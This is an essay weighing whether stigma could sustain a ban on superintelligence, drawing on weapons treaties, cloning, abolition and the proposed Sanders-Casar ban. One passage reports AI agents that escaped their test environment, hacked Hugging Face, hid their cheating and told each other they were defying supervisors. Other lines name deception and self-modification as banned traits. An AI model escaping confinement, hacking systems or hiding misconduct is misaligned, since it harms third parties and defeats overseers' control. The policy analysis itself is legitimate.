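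UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports that the treaty has 75 parties and 26 further signatories. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor has any member of NATO. The United States, Britain and France said in 2017 that they would never join, arguing that nuclear deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for over seventy years. In 2020 the American government wrote to countries that had ratified the treaty, calling ratification a strategic error and asking them to withdraw, which suggests that the treaty had at least some effect.

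In Adler-Nissen's terms, these governments reject the label and partly apply it to their critics. They say that they share the goal of disarmament, but that the treaty's supporters are irresponsible to pursue it by a method that ignores the threats these governments face. The treaty's parties make the reverse accusation. Their declaration of March 2025 described deterrence as resting on a risk that threatens everyone's survival. MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025) calls the declaration the strongest condemnation of deterrence by any multinational forum. Germany and Norway had sent observers to the parties' first two meetings but did not attend the one that issued the declaration.

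The TPNW has had no visible effect on nuclear arsenals, and some nuclear-armed states are enlarging theirs, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The treaty may have strengthened the older taboo on using nuclear weapons. In November 2022, five months after the TPNW's members condemned all nuclear threats, the leaders of the G20 called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Russia's threats over Ukraine probably did more than the treaty to prompt that statement, which did not address possession.

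The first TPNW review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026 and was due to end on 4 December with an action plan for the next five years. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that members wanted to bring in more countries and develop a way to verify disarmament. But the treaty had gained only two parties since March 2025, and any plan its members adopt will bind only governments without nuclear weapons.

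### Banks and voters

Campaigners have also tried to influence nuclear-armed states through their suppliers. In January 2018, six months after the TPNW was adopted, ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced that it would sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons. But not all divestment resulted from the treaty, since Norway's state pension fund had begun excluding such companies more than a decade before it.

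Divestment is a good way to spread stigma, because a bank's list of excluded companies puts the makers of a weapon next to the makers of cigarettes. It is weaker as financial pressure. When a pension fund sells its shares, another investor buys them, and the company suffers only if so many investors refuse to buy that it has to pay more to raise money. Lockheed Martin and Boeing also sell to a government that wants the weapons. Textron could drop cluster munitions when orders fell, but a company is unlikely to abandon a missile programme that its government regards as essential.

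Voters in allied countries are more sympathetic to the TPNW than their governments are. Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog surveyed people in Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, and found that about three-quarters supported joining. In an experiment, they showed some respondents arguments against the treaty and subjected others to social pressure. Support fell, but a majority in every group still favoured joining. In the Netherlands, a survey by Michal Onderco and colleagues found that people were more willing for their country to join alongside allies or nuclear-armed states than alone.

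Neither government has joined. Supporting a treaty in a survey is also easy, and the American experiments on nuclear use show that opinions can change quickly once respondents imagine a war that puts their own soldiers at risk.

### A superintelligence ban without the countries that could build it

The landmine treaty did better than the TPNW partly because its members had weapons to give up. ICBL-CMC list 36 parties that used to make antipersonnel mines, and members have destroyed over 55 million mines. When Britain or Italy criticised a country for making mines, it could point out that its own factories had stopped making them. South Africa and Kazakhstan, both TPNW members, gave up nuclear weapons long before the treaty, but no government has disarmed in order to join.

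A ban joined mostly by countries that couldn't build superintelligence would look much more like the TPNW. Its members would be giving up nothing they had, and the United States and China could call it an easy gesture for countries without their responsibilities, as the nuclear powers say of the TPNW. A few countries with no leading AI company could still put pressure on the holdouts. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. If they joined and stopped supplying the holdouts, the ban would have some force, though more from the embargo than from stigma.

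Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, proposes something closer to the Ottawa model in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home first, then build a coalition for a worldwide ban. Google DeepMind is based in London, so Britain would be making a real sacrifice, and other governments might take its criticism more seriously. However, the research could move to California.

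Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, concludes that campaigns against weapons need uncertainty about policy, a chance to reframe the issue, money and strategic partners. This gives some hope for a campaign against superintelligence, because policy on it is uncertain and few governments have built their defences around it the way nuclear-armed states have built theirs around nuclear weapons.

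Supporters of a ban have a stronger reply, that the leading states would join to save themselves. Scher argues that superintelligence would kill its makers too, so a government that understood this would not want to race to build it. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same argument. Browne agrees that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control.

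Finland, threatened by Russia, has a reason to want minefields because they endanger Russian soldiers much more than Finnish ministers. A government that expected superintelligence to kill its own leaders first would not build it, even if a rival threatened them. But fear would then be enough to deter that government, and stigma would hardly be necessary.

Stigma would matter more if leaders were only half convinced of the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares accept on their website that a government might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of gaining great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. For such cases they recommend a coalition ready to use force, and their example includes the United States, China and Russia. This assumes the most powerful states have already joined, so it doesn't help a ban they have yet to join.

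The history of weapons bans gives half-convinced governments little reason to hold back alone. Finland left the ban on mines when it felt threatened, even though its army had recently thought it could do without them. A government that thought a rival was about to build superintelligence would feel much more threatened, and would expect much more from the technology than Finland expects from a million mines.

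A ban without the leading states might still reverse the burden of proof, as the landmine campaign did. If a hundred countries had outlawed superintelligence, American and Chinese officials would have to keep explaining why it was safe to build. The nuclear powers have had to explain themselves since 2017, and they cite deterrence, which many of their citizens and allies accept. Governments that want superintelligence would need an equally convincing explanation of how they would control it.

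## Can people be brought to condemn making something that does not yet exist?

A campaign against superintelligence has no victims to photograph, unlike the campaign against landmines, which had pictures of children on crutches. A government asked to justify its research can also truthfully say that superintelligence has never hurt anyone.

Governments adopt a pre-emptive ban before anyone has built or used the thing it forbids, so the revulsion behind the ban can't come from experience of that thing. People also need to be able to recognise when somebody has broken the ban. They could be horrified by the idea of superintelligence and still be unable to tell whether a company had made it.

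The 1899 ban on gas shells came before the shells existed, but its supporters could draw on an old taboo against poison. Supporters of some more recent bans and campaigns had to find other sources of revulsion.

### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers from a distance. The International Committee of the Red Cross campaigned for a ban, with support from Sweden and other governments. In October 1995 a conference in Vienna adopted a protocol against laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye. The ban was only just pre-emptive, because a Chinese company had offered such a laser for sale that year and the US Army had been developing a rifle-mounted one, which the Pentagon cancelled that autumn.

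Hardly anyone had been a victim of blinding laser weapons, but people didn't need to see a victim to condemn them, because anyone can shut their eyes and imagine being blind. The Red Cross argued that blindness is an unusually terrible wound because surgeons can't repair it. Critics could reasonably ask why an army may kill a man but not blind him, though that objection failed, as it had with gas.

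Armies gave up very little under the protocol, which still lets them use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, wreck enemy sensors and dazzle people temporarily, and excuses accidental blinding. No state has since openly used a laser designed to blind, but armies can disable soldiers with rifles and shells instead, so the ban has never been tested against a strong military need for such lasers.

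### Cloned children and edited embryos

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. About nine in ten Americans told pollsters that cloning a human being would be wrong, and later that year UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural body, declared it contrary to human dignity. Many countries outlawed it. Nobody had cloned a person at the time, and no one has credibly claimed to since, even though the United States never passed a federal ban.

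Some of the revulsion at human cloning came from novels like *Brave New World* and from the thought of a girl who is her own mother's twin. The birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, made human cloning seem close. She was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, which suggested that the first experiments on humans would also fail many times. The bioethicist Leon Kass argued that repugnance at cloning was a kind of wisdom, even in people who couldn't explain it.

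The weakness in Kass's argument is that many people had felt much the same about in vitro fertilisation. Theologians and some doctors condemned it before anyone had managed it. Then Louise Brown was born healthy in 1978, and most of the horror faded over the following years. Revulsion at something that does not yet exist can fade once the first example turns out well. Supporters of a superintelligence ban might answer that nobody would get to see how the first superintelligence turned out before deciding whether to allow it. But an AI system just short of superintelligence could still cure a disease, and that might weaken revulsion at superintelligence itself, as Louise Brown's birth did for IVF.

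People lost almost nothing by giving up human cloning, since couples who wanted children had better ways to have them. Cloning was also dangerous and technically difficult, so stigma doesn't fully explain its absence. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against cloning babies. The United States and others insisted that it also forbid cloning embryos for medical research, which many governments hoped would lead to cures. The talks produced only a non-binding declaration in 2005, which passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Nearly every government found cloned babies repugnant, but many didn't extend that judgment to a useful technique that relied on much of the same science.

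Heritable embryo editing means changing an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants will inherit. Many countries had banned it before anyone tried it, but by 2017 scientists were becoming more open to it, and the US National Academies accepted that trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict conditions. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited twin girls as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Doctors already had safer ways to stop their father, who had the virus, from passing it on. Prominent geneticists called for a moratorium, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

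After He Jiankui's experiment, supporters of the ban on gene-edited babies could for the first time point to two real children and a culprit. The ban also remained easy to comply with, because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos screened instead. Even so, the disgrace had begun to wear off within seven years. In 2025 at least three American start-ups, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, were working towards edited babies, and Preventive had raised about $30 million. Three professional bodies for gene and cell therapy responded by calling for a ten-year moratorium. Preventive says that it wants to prevent inherited disease and will go no further unless the method proves safe, much as India claims to be a responsible nuclear power. At least among these investors, the stigma applies to He's recklessness but not to the goal of making edited babies.

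### Killer robots

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of activist groups, began work in 2013 and took its imagery from science fiction. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down students. The campaigners make a good moral argument that a machine should not decide to kill a person, and most people understand it immediately.

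Armies would give up much more here than with lasers. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish an attack by itself is very valuable. Autonomy also comes in degrees. For decades, warships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles without an order. A drone whose pilot chooses a tank and lets software steer the last few hundred metres is somewhere between a guided missile and the weapon in the film.

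Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the same convention that produced the laser protocol. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia against, and a year later the United States joined Russia in opposing a similar resolution. The Geneva experts had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement, and the UN Secretary-General had asked for a binding treaty by the end of that year. In late 2026, no treaty against these weapons was in force.

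These cases suggest that people can condemn something before it exists if it resembles something they already dread and they would lose little by giving it up. Killer robots meet the first condition but not the second, and the campaign against them has produced mostly talk.

There are films about superintelligence too, but the AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 may be a closer parallel to Dolly. They broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents hid their cheating and told one another that they were violating what their supervisors had asked, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, lists further escapes by models from Anthropic and Meta. Like Dolly, these incidents make an imagined thing seem closer, but a break-in at a software company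 gives people much less to look at than a sheep did.

### Why taboos prefer lines of kind

The taboo against cannibalism separates people from food, so eating even a mouthful of human flesh breaks it. A speed limit, by contrast, marks a point on a scale. Driving at 72 where the limit is 70 is illegal, but people don't shun the driver for it.

Thomas Schelling made this point about gas. If armies may use "some gas", they have to agree on how much, where and against whom, but "no gas" needs no discussion. A ban on a whole kind of thing is also harder to erode in small steps than a limit on degree, such as a speed limit. A driver going 72 can argue that 71 was fine and 73 is hardly different. The officials who rejected Samuel Cohen's nearly harmless nuclear weapons left no room for this argument, because they treated any nuclear explosion as over the line.

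AI models improve by degrees, in some skills earlier than others, so there may be no day on which a model plainly becomes superintelligent.

People do sometimes come to respect a limit drawn at one point on a continuum. In 1984 a British committee recommended that scientists should not grow human embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days, roughly when the body's main axis starts to form. Britain made this the law, other countries copied it, and researchers came to treat day 14 as a moral boundary, although day 13 isn't very different. For decades the limit didn't restrict their work, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 two teams reached 12 or 13 days, and five years later the international society of stem cell researchers dropped its blanket prohibition on going further. So people can attach some moral weight to a number, but this limit began to weaken around the time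 it started to restrict research.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a US ban on superintelligence. Sanders introduced the Senate bill on 23 September 2026 and Casar introduced the House bill the next day, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports. MeriTalk gives the date as 3 September, but that day's press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the bill as "forthcoming legislation", and Axios noted that the full text was not yet out. Both bills went to committee, and neither has become law.

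The sponsors' description of what they were banning changed in those three weeks. An early summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A critic could argue that chatbots already qualified. The release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". This bar is still lower than that of the Statement on Superintelligence, which requires a system to significantly outperform all humans at essentially everything. The release also doesn't specify whether "human" means an average person or the best expert in each field.

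Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. This criterion is a better basis for stigma, because anyone can see what is wrong with such a machine. But it is hard to apply, because nobody can safely test a system by letting it try to overthrow the government.

The bill therefore also bans systems that show any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to the libertarian magazine Reason, these include the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

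The bill also regulates other advanced AI, which the House version generally defines as systems whose training took at least 10^25 operations. A new secretary of AI would adjust this threshold every year. It is ten times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so a company could still train a model like DeepSeek-R1. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune anything above the threshold, or deploy a system they hadn't yet released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. After that, they would have to submit plans before starting development and get approval before releasing the result.

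The pause is temporary, but the ban on superintelligence is permanent, which makes the Act closer to a taboo than the Statement is.

Under the bill described in Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, some company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could go to prison for up to 20 years for violations that were merely reckless. Others could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could lose its intellectual property or be forced to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison terms to the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. This may be an attempt to extend some of the stigma of nuclear weapons to a technology that does not yet exist.

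### Does the ban catch AI that people already use?

In Reason in November 2026, Del Schlangen objected that the bill would outlaw the models the leading companies were then developing. He cited the sponsors' press release, in which they said that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both abilities as forbidden traits. He also cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

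Schlangen seems to be right about the text. The trait of deceiving humans supports his case better than the two traits he chose, because ordinary chatbots can already do it. The bill forbids possessing such systems as well as building them, so read literally, it might cover anyone with a capable model on a laptop.

The sponsors can reply that they meant the bill to cover present systems. Casar says that it would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including the ability of AI to develop new AI in place of humans. A ban that applied only once superintelligence existed would come too late, so the law has to forbid something earlier, as legislators often do. Building a bomb in a garage, for example, is a crime even if the bomb never goes off.

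This defends the bill well as a law, but it is a poor argument for stigma. A nurse who asks a chatbot to explain a drug interaction will probably find a law silly if it treats the chatbot as monstrous. Casar seems aware of this risk, since he talks about medical breakthroughs and stresses that the bill would not pause all AI.

President Trump has made the word "superintelligence" harder for campaigners to use. In the week Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence, he told the UN General Assembly that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him promising to "encourage" superintelligence, "not rein it in". If the name catches on, a campaign to stigmatise superintelligence will sound like a campaign against all AI, including everyday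 tools such as spam filters.

### A number or an act?

A ban can avoid arguments about definitions by forbidding something measurable that comes well before the danger. Scher and colleagues do this in their treaty by limiting computation. A company knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before starting it, so it can't claim the result was a surprise. Inspectors also don't have to decide whether a machine is cleverer than a person.

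Any such number marks only a difference of degree. Lawyers would advise companies on how to stay just under it, and better methods would let smaller runs produce more capable models. The Act's annual adjustment is sensible for that reason, but it would also make it harder for people to see the limit as a moral one. The 14-day rule became a moral boundary partly because it stayed at 14 days. If the committee had revised it every year, scientists would probably have thought of it as an administrative rule.

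Another way is to forbid an act. The ban on cloning works this way in countries such as Britain, where scientists may clone an embryo for research under licence but may not put it in a womb, which everyone in the clinic would know about.

For AI, the most likely candidate for condemnation is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. In November 2026 Casar posted "Ban RSI" and proposed a "skinny bill" covering only that, which he thought might even attract some Republicans. Such a bill would need to do better than the current one, which, according to Schlangen, mentions RSI once and never defines it.

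Whether recursive self-improvement could be stigmatized would depend on how it is defined. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* uses the term for any use of AI to automate AI development. An engineer who has a model write some of her training code is arguably already doing a little of that, and it would be hard to make her feel ashamed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. That makes sense for something companies already do to some extent, but breaking the limit would feel like a minor offense, as speeding does.

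Common Dreams describes a narrower version, AI models that build more advanced versions of themselves "without human input". This is much closer to a difference in kind than one of degree. Someone can be blamed for doing it, and the objection can be stated in one sentence, that nobody should let a machine build its successor with no person in charge. An engineer told to set it up would know what she was being asked to do.

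A ban on unsupervised self-improvement would still run into the difficulty that has held up the talks on autonomous weapons, which is deciding what counts as human control. A company could appoint a supervisor who approves a thousand changes an hour without reading them, and claim that a human was in charge. Courts can deal with such shams, and onlookers can often recognise them, but borderline cases in which a company acts in good faith would be hard to judge. Such a ban looks like the best one available for stigma to support, though it wouldn't stop people from building superintelligence slowly and under supervision. It would have to work alongside limits on computation, which have no taboo behind them.

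### Respectable systems just below the line

The permissive effect could help the makers of AI that falls just short of superintelligence. The laser protocol left dazzling lasers lawful, and manufacturers can truthfully advertise them as non-blinding. Some American companies now offer to rank embryos by predicted intelligence, and they can point out that they don't edit them. The stigma on editing didn't create that business, but it makes ranking look better by comparison.

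An AI company could likewise say that it respects the ban on superintelligence, even if its model puts people out of work or helps a government spy on its citizens. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, it could also point to a federal licence from the Department of Artificial Intelligence, which is a stronger endorsement than simply not being stigmatised.

Most supporters want some of this effect. The campaign against chemical weapons would have failed if it had made chlorine in swimming pools shameful, and Casar's medical breakthroughs have to come from respectable companies. The danger is greatest for systems close to the line, which may be nearly as hazardous as those beyond it. The bill tries to deal with these systems by listing forbidden traits, but a longer list covers more of the AI that people use at work and makes the ban look less like a line around something monstrous.

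## Can a stigma hold against something thought to be worth a great deal of money?

Chemical weapons never earned anyone much money. Armies paid to make, guard and eventually destroy them, so a government that renounced gas gave up a military option but saved money on storage. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI at any given time, is already a huge business. A government that banned its next stage would have to overcome opposition from companies, shareholders and generals who all expect to gain from it.

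A critic of the ban can accept that shame helped to restrain the use of gas and still doubt that it would restrain AI. On this view, the taboo on gas held because there was little incentive to break it.

### The sums at stake

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported revenue of about $17 billion. OpenAI took in $10 billion, according to an unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, though the two companies count revenue differently. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) calculate that the companies' combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. They think both are growing about as fast as, or faster than, any company of their size ever has.

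Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Including private sales to companies such as Google and Microsoft, it raised more than $107 billion, the largest sum ever for a stock market debut, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). When trading closed that day, the company was worth $1.3 trillion or $1.8 trillion, depending on which shares are counted. The Paypers, in *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, expects the sale to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. These employees are among the people a stigma would most need to reach.

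Investment is larger still. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, calculates from company plans that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX may together spend as much as $828 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other equipment. By comparison, the United States is spending roughly $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year.

Armed forces also want AI for intelligence, hacking, logistics and weapons that aim themselves. Governments like to be seen to lead in AI, whereas mustard gas was never a source of economic prestige.

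AI's financial value is less certain than it looks, though. Business Today's *OpenAI's revenue hits $10 billion* reports that OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. Four of the five big spenders spent more on buildings and equipment that quarter than their operations brought in. On 30 October, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors were worried about this spending. If AI proved to be a bubble, a ban would have fewer rich opponents. But investors who sell because they fear a loss don't think the product is shameful, and they will buy again when it looks profitable.

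Nobody has yet earned anything from superintelligence. Today's AI revenue comes from chatbots, coding tools and other AI that supporters of a ban mostly want to keep.

### AI and arms control compared

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, develops the objection more systematically. He argues that AI developers are trapped because each does better by racing ahead whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone slowed down. He then compares AI with the weapons that governments have partly managed to control.

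| | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
| Separating civilian from military use | Partly possible | Possible, by checking enrichment | Impossible |
| Verification | Visible facilities | Detectable materials | Software that nobody can observe |
| Cost to reputation | High | High | Low, since AI brings prestige |
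| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Conventional weapons | None |
| Time available | Decades | Decades | Years |
| Who wants it | Armed forces | Armed forces | Armed forces and business |

AI gets the worst rating in every row. The ratings are one man's judgment, in a preliminary working paper that he wrote with help from AI chatbots and on which he asks experts for criticism. Some of them look too harsh. He rates the barriers to entry as low but puts the cost of developing a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Software is hard to observe, but it is trained in very large data centres full of identifiable chips.

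His evidence from the war in Ukraine is also weaker than he suggests. Both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to using thousands within two years, despite earlier international talks on weapons. This shows that countries at war adopt useful weapons quickly, but it is a weak test of stigma, because hardly anyone had argued that flying a drone was disgraceful.

The row on reputation matters most here. Dasdan thinks that leading in AI brings prestige and that holding back looks weak. That is a fair description of 2025, but reputations can change, unlike the physics of a chip. In 1926 a veterans' organisation was calling gas humane, but after a century of treaties and campaigns, gas is now highly damaging to reputation. Dasdan is inconsistent about nuclear weapons. He rates them as highly damaging to reputation in his table, but writes in his text that they bring a mixture of stigma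 and prestige, which fits India's experience better.

So the fact that AI does little harm to reputations can't show that a campaign to stigmatize it would fail. The other rows support that conclusion better. If AI is as valuable and as hard to replace as Dasdan says, many people will have an interest in keeping it respectable.

Critics of the nuclear comparison often say that the weapons cases are useless for thinking about AI, and Hatz lists their reasons in her review of 43 studies. AI has thousands of purposes rather than one narrow one, private firms rather than governments build most of it, and there is no agreement about its risks similar to the broad alarm after Hiroshima.

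Hatz accepts these differences but finds that much of the research doesn't depend on the two technologies being alike. Some authors borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted nuclear deterrence to data centres. Others look for mistakes to avoid, and they can learn from the differences too. For example, a researcher who works out why the nuclear inspectorate would struggle to police software has learned something useful about AI. The history can also make bold proposals easier to discuss, since serious people in the 1940s considered the Baruch Plan.

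This is a good defence of the research, but it gives only modest support to a ban on superintelligence. Great powers once discussed giving up the bomb, which makes a ban easier to imagine but no more likely to work, especially as they kept their bombs. Cases in which someone stood to lose money are better evidence of whether a stigma can hold against financial interests.

### How the chemical industry kept its chemicals

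Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, and factories now use it to make the foam in mattresses. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore couldn't ban poisons outright. They adopted the general purpose criterion, under which any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against gas, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A waterworks may keep a tank of chlorine, for example, but the same chlorine is a chemical weapon if an air force drops it on a town in a barrel.

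The rule also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet. The nerve agent used in Salisbury in 2018 was not on any of the Convention's lists until governments added its chemical family the following year, but using it as a weapon was already illegal.

Inspectors use the lists, called schedules, to decide where to look. Schedule 1 contains substances with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin, and a country may hold no more than a tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both mustard gas and ballpoint ink. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, including phosgene. Companies report production above certain amounts, and in a normal year inspectors visit more than two hundred plants. Companies can hide trade secrets unrelated to the treaty.

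American chemical firms lobbied against the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s, but in 1997 their trade association lobbied the US Senate to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention. By then the firms had almost no weapons business to lose, and they disliked being linked to poison gas. They had helped to design the inspections, so they knew the inspections would be acceptable to them. The treaty also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, and the association warned that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States didn't join.

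AI companies have some of the same motives. Anthropic warned investors in its share-sale filing that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company with that worry might welcome a ban on whatever was most likely to cause such an incident, if it could keep selling everything else.

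The companies could still object to inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because American drug companies feared losing their trade secrets, even though they had no interest in making germ weapons. Inspectors at an AI company would examine how it trains its models, which is about the most valuable secret it has.

A deeper problem with copying the Convention is that its general purpose criterion depends on what a chemical is for. People who fear superintelligence think it would be dangerous whatever its makers intended, so a laboratory that built one to cure cancer would be as guilty as one that built it to win a war. They would have to treat superintelligence more like sarin, which is dangerous in itself and has almost no peaceful use. But many people expect superintelligence to have more peaceful uses than anything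 ever made.

### The slave trade

A stigma can also succeed against something that is itself profitable. In the late eighteenth century Britain was the leading slave-trading nation, and its Caribbean colonies used enslaved people to grow sugar. In 1807 Parliament banned the trade, and for the next sixty years Britain tried to stop other countries' slave trading too. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that this effort cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income every year, and that some 5,000 Britons died in it. Much of the cost came from damage to the sugar colonies, whose competitors went on buying slaves.

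The same share of American national income today would be well over $500 billion a year, comparable to what the five technology companies are spending on equipment. A rich country can evidently bear costs on that scale for a moral cause.

The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up the slave trade because it no longer needed it. If he was right, abolition would be another case of people giving up something of little value. Most historians now reject his claim that the trade was already in decline. In *Econocide*, Seymour Drescher argued that it was still thriving when Parliament ended it.

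Abolition took a long time, however. Campaigners founded their London committee in 1787, and MPs voted down the first abolition bill in 1791. Perhaps 300,000 people stopped buying West Indian sugar, by one campaigner's estimate, but Parliament only banned the slave trade in 1807. Slavery itself remained lawful in the colonies until the 1830s, when Parliament paid the owners £20 million in compensation. About a quarter of all the Africans shipped across the Atlantic made the voyage after Britain banned the trade, and the last known voyages took place in the 1860s.

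Britain also relied on much more than shame to stop other countries from trading slaves. It paid Portugal and Spain to restrict the trade. The Royal Navy seized foreign slave ships, and after it entered Brazilian ports to do so in 1850, Brazil passed an effective ban. The stigma had its effect mainly inside Britain, where it led voters and MPs to pay for the campaign.

Even in Britain, the stigma against slavery didn't need to convince everyone. Kaufmann and Pape think abolition was driven mainly by a religious minority who believed slavery was corrupting their own country, and who had enough votes in Parliament that governments needed their support. This should encourage campaigners against superintelligence, who are also a minority. But they lack two advantages the abolitionists had. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano could describe what had happened to them, and people could still eat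 sugar after abolition because free workers could cut the cane.

### Reactors, crops and oil

Stigmas against other profitable technologies have held only in some places. Austria finished building a nuclear power station in the 1970s and then voted never to switch it on. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023, soon after losing most of its Russian gas. Nuclear power carries no such stigma next door in France, where it supplies about two-thirds of the electricity.

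The stigma against nuclear power has weakened in recent years as demand for electricity has grown. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for its data centres from an undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, the site of America's worst nuclear accident. The deal meant the owner could afford to restart the reactor. Investors have also returned to embryo editing after seeing a market for it.

The stigma on genetically modified crops depends largely on what shoppers can see. European consumers don't want to eat them, European farmers grow very few, and supermarkets avoid products that would have to carry a label. Yet Europe imports millions of tonnes of modified soya to feed its animals, and meat from those animals needs no label. In America, more than 90% of maize and soya is genetically modified. A stigma on superintelligence might be limited in the same way, with companies avoiding the word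 and customers still buying what the systems produced.

Campaigners against fossil fuels have persuaded many universities and pension funds to sell their shares in oil companies. But the largest of those companies made record profits in 2022, and fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. Coal use has fallen much more than oil use in some rich countries, and Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. Shame about the climate contributed to coal's decline, but so did gas and wind power, which could replace the electricity coal had supplied.

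In all these cases the stigma held best where people had something else to use. Germans could burn other fuels, European shoppers had ordinary maize, and the British had gas. Dasdan's claim that AI has no substitute is therefore one of his most important. It is plausible for AI as a whole, but AI that isn't superintelligent is an obvious substitute for superintelligence. If that substitute is good enough, a ban would require much less sacrifice than the revenue figures suggest.

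### Can people have the useful AI without superintelligence?

Supporters of a ban think so. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti distinguishes AI in general, which he calls "vital for defence, science, and economic competitiveness", from superintelligence, which he describes as swarms of autonomous systems that no human can control. He runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that has given American congressional offices a draft bill to ban superintelligence and let companies continue working on other AI. On this account, the ban would be like outlawing sarin while keeping the rest of the chemical industry.

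Critics reply that the same research, chips and models lead to both. Dasdan makes the most sweeping version of this argument, claiming that civilian and military AI are identical technologies put to different uses. He is largely right, but Miotti wants to draw a different line. A ban on superintelligence would apply to hospitals as much as to armies, so it would require telling very capable systems from those that are too capable, rather than civilian AI from military AI.

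A stigma against superintelligence would be hard to maintain because AI companies compete by releasing better models every few months, and each better model is a step towards superintelligence. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing to mean that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If he is right, the leading company considers this dangerous experiment necessary to stay in business.

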